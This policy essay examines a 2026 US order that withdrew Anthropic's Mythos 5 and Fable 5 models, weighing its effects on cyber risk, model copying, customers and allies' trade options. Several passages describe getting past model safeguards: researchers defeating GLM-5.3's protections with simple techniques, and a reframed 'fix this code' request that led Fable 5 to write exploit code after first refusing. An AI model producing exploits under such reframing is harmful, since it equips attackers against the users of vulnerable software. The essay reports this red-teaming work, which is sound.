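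AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's big jump in cyber ability in April. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 largely settled that question. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete working exploits, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. They got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

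If the lag stays at about five months, anyone will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by around April 2027. It could easily take longer, since Zero Energy was a much harder test than the one Mythos Preview passed.

Five months can still be valuable. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and partners in Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team used a single release to fix 271 bugs the model had found. Repairs elsewhere were slower. By late May, open-source projects had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

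That is the best evidence for restricting access, but it supports limited release, in which a developer gives the model first to trusted defenders it chooses. The June order took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including those defenders.

The order also covered only one developer. On June 23, while Mythos 5 was still offline, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, and that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, an adversary could have evaded the block. R Street, an American think tank, points out that a foreigner can hide their location with a VPN, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding a model's answers abroad.

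Some attackers do not need American models. Over a few days in late September and early October, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### Slowing the copying of models

Chinese developers have a strong reason to copy American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and MiniMax combined. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can save developers with so little computing power a lot of it, so cutting off those answers might slow them down considerably.

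How much it would lose is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 23 argued that models copied this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. If he is right, the copying does more damage than the White House thought, which strengthens the case for stopping it.

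A ban based on nationality is a poor way to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing federal investigations, reports that major Chinese developers collected American models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Another question about citizenship will not deter people who already lie about who they are. Anthropic's complete shutdown of Fable 5 prevented anyone from copying it for 18 days, but other American models stayed online, and nobody has shown that a Chinese developer fell behind as a result.

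The effect of chip controls, which have a longer record, is also disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of restrictions failed to hold China back, citing the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Epoch's spending figures suggest that Chinese developers are still short of computing power, though controls are only one possible reason.

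### Gaining time to fix a flaw

A great advantage of hosted models is that developers can take them offline when something goes wrong, repair them and bring them back. If someone had found a way to make Fable 5 attack power grids on request, few people would have objected to shutting it down immediately.

In June, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and the model was back online in under three weeks. The order worked in the sense that the flaw got fixed, but Anthropic could have trained the classifier without taking the model offline. The shutdown was worthwhile only if the jailbreak was dangerous before the fix, and Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do what the jailbroken model could do.

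According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added others of their own and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, and they then asked it to "fix this code". Defenders make that request every day, but CEPA's account leaves out that Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws.

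Officials also said they needed time to strengthen the government's own systems. That could be a better justification than the jailbreak, but they have not said what they did with the 18 days.

### Customers who switch

Buyers who lose a product, or fear losing it, may look for another supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite three competing models released soon after the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

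Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but GLM-5.2 came out within days of Lutnick's letter, and training such a model takes much longer.

Their usage figures have a similar problem. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Almost all of that growth must have come before the order, because the article appeared only 19 days after it, on July 1. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, had concluded before the order that Chinese models seemed to have matched or even passed their rivals in adoption.

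The House investigation that began in April provides more recent figures. Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts runs on a customized Qwen model and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses another to summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company pays the Chinese developers for these models, so sales figures don't include this use.

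None of this growth can be traced to the June order. Airbnb and DoorDash are American companies, and the committee found that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. Measuring the order's effect would require comparing what foreign customers used before and after June 12, and none of these figures does that. The order may have made some buyers more cautious, but the evidence is mostly what politicians and competitors said at the time.

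If customers switch, they may not switch back quickly. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system. The chairmen of the two House committees behind the investigation compare the situation to Huawei's, whose equipment Congress eventually paid billions of dollars to remove from American telephone networks.

### Encryption and satellites

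William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls can be too loose or too strict. Loose controls let adversaries get technology with military uses. Overly strict ones deprive American companies of the revenue that pays for their next products, while foreign buyers switch to other suppliers or help create new ones. His examples of overly strict controls include past restrictions on encryption and commercial satellites.

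Under US export controls in the 1990s, American companies could easily export only weak encryption. Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption themselves, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the controls the following year. But the weak export versions remained in ordinary software for years. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using them and then read the traffic.

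Satellites followed a similar course. In 1998 Congress voted to put commercial communications satellites under the much stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), because it feared that American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets. A European competitor then sold "ITAR-free" satellites, which China could launch because they supposedly contained no controlled American parts. Congress allowed looser rules again in 2013. Sakana makes customers the same offer in its slogan about export controls.

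Satellites are a closer precedent for frontier models than encryption is. Only a handful of companies have the money and chips to train a leading model, while a few good programmers can write an encryption program, so new competitors will take longer to appear. But the Europeans needed years to redesign their satellites, whereas Chinese open-weight models were already available when Lutnick sent his letter.

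Reinsch is just as critical of people who want to sell American technology everywhere, because some of it will inevitably reach China and Russia. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent. He would prefer the United States to "run faster" than its competitors. That would help American companies, but it wouldn't protect a hospital from an attacker using a model from last spring.

### Was it a "kill switch"?

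Many Europeans took the June order as proof that Washington could and would cut them off. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the right, urged support for Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." In India, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that every country needs AI models trained, hosted and governed within its own borders. She heads an alliance of Indian start-ups, some of which might benefit from such a policy.

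The French law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks they misread what happened. Officials reportedly wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, but the strongest law they could use immediately was export controls, which apply only to foreigners. On this view, the distinction between Americans and foreigners came from the law rather than from a wish to harm allies.

He is convincing about June 12 but less so about what came next. On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, and foreign partners were still waiting for access even after he lifted all the restrictions. At that point the administration did treat Americans and allies differently. It had also been uneasy for months about how many foreign organizations Anthropic was giving access to.

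Christakis agrees that a bank in Paris can lose access to a model overnight, which matters more to the bank than the administration's motives. He also criticizes the order for shutting out French and British defenders while not applying to a criminal with an American passport.

### What dependent countries can do

Governments and companies have five main ways to reduce their exposure to access restrictions, and most programs aimed at this began before the June order.

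| Response | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Build a domestic model | A foreign order to withdraw the model | The supply of chips, and the gap in quality |
| Host an American closed model locally | Data leaving the country | An order to the American developer |
| Host an open-weight model locally | Withdrawal of the version already downloaded | Access to later versions |
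| Use several suppliers | An order against one developer | An order against all American developers |
| Get a promise of continued access | A supplier that gives in too easily | A binding order from its government |

**Domestic models** are what most people mean by sovereign AI. India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model in April 2025, and Swiss universities released an open one called Apertus that September. No foreign government can switch these models off. But they are far behind the best American models, and a country that uses only its own is less able to defend itself against cyberattacks. Responding to Europeans who said they were better off without Fable 5, Christakis argues that their hospitals and banks need the best tools to find security flaws before attackers do.

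Many national projects save money by starting from another developer's model weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. These countries can keep the versions they have downloaded, but they rely on Alibaba for the next one. Beijing has considered export limits, and the House committee notes that some Chinese licenses now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

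How much **local hosting** protects a company depends on what is hosted. Amazon has built a separate European cloud in Germany, run by EU residents. This helps with privacy and could keep ordinary software running during a dispute. But an order against the developer of a closed American model could still affect the model on those servers, and the US government claims authority over American weights wherever they are. An open-weight model avoids that risk, and AISI lists this among the benefits of such models.

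Using several suppliers would have helped in June, when a company could switch from Fable 5 to an OpenAI model. But for the last few days of the month, most foreign customers couldn't use either developer's newest models, so at least one supplier should be outside the United States.

**Promises of access** are the cheapest and weakest option. Microsoft promised European governments in 2025 that it would go to court if anyone ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but it would still have to obey the order if it lost. A promise from the US government would be stronger, though a later administration could break it. The AI Diffusion Rule gave allies easier access to model weights, and the next administration abandoned it within four months.

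After the June order, a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Equal treatment would be of limited use, because it would still allow a shutdown that also covers Americans. A promise of advance notice would help more. Christakis criticizes Washington for giving allies no notice or chance to comment. Even two days' warning would have let a British hospital switch models before the weekend.

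### Why trade law gives little help

France or India would have difficulty challenging an American restriction at the World Trade Organization (WTO), partly because the WTO's rules were not written for a country that refuses to sell a service. The main agreement on goods forbids most export bans, but it doesn't cover a hosted model, which is a service. The agreement on services mainly protects foreign suppliers, and a French bank that subscribes to Claude is a customer. A French company that sells AI-based software to Americans would have a slightly better case, because losing the model could hurt it as a supplier.

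Even if the rules did apply, the United States would rely on their security exceptions. These let a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as a war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself whether it meets these conditions. WTO panels have disagreed since 2019, when one ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022, another panel found that American tensions with China over Hong Kong were not serious enough to count as an emergency. By that standard, a jailbreak that Amazon found in one model would probably not count either.

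But winning that argument would achieve very little. The United States appealed the 2022 ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020 because it blocks new appointments. The appeal cannot be heard, so the ruling has no legal force. A new case would probably end the same way. It would also take a year or more, only a government could bring it, and WTO rulings do not normally compensate for past losses.

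Newer trade agreements can be even less helpful. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets each country take any measures it considers necessary for its own essential security, even when there is no war or emergency. Canada would therefore find it very hard to use that agreement to help the customer in Toronto.
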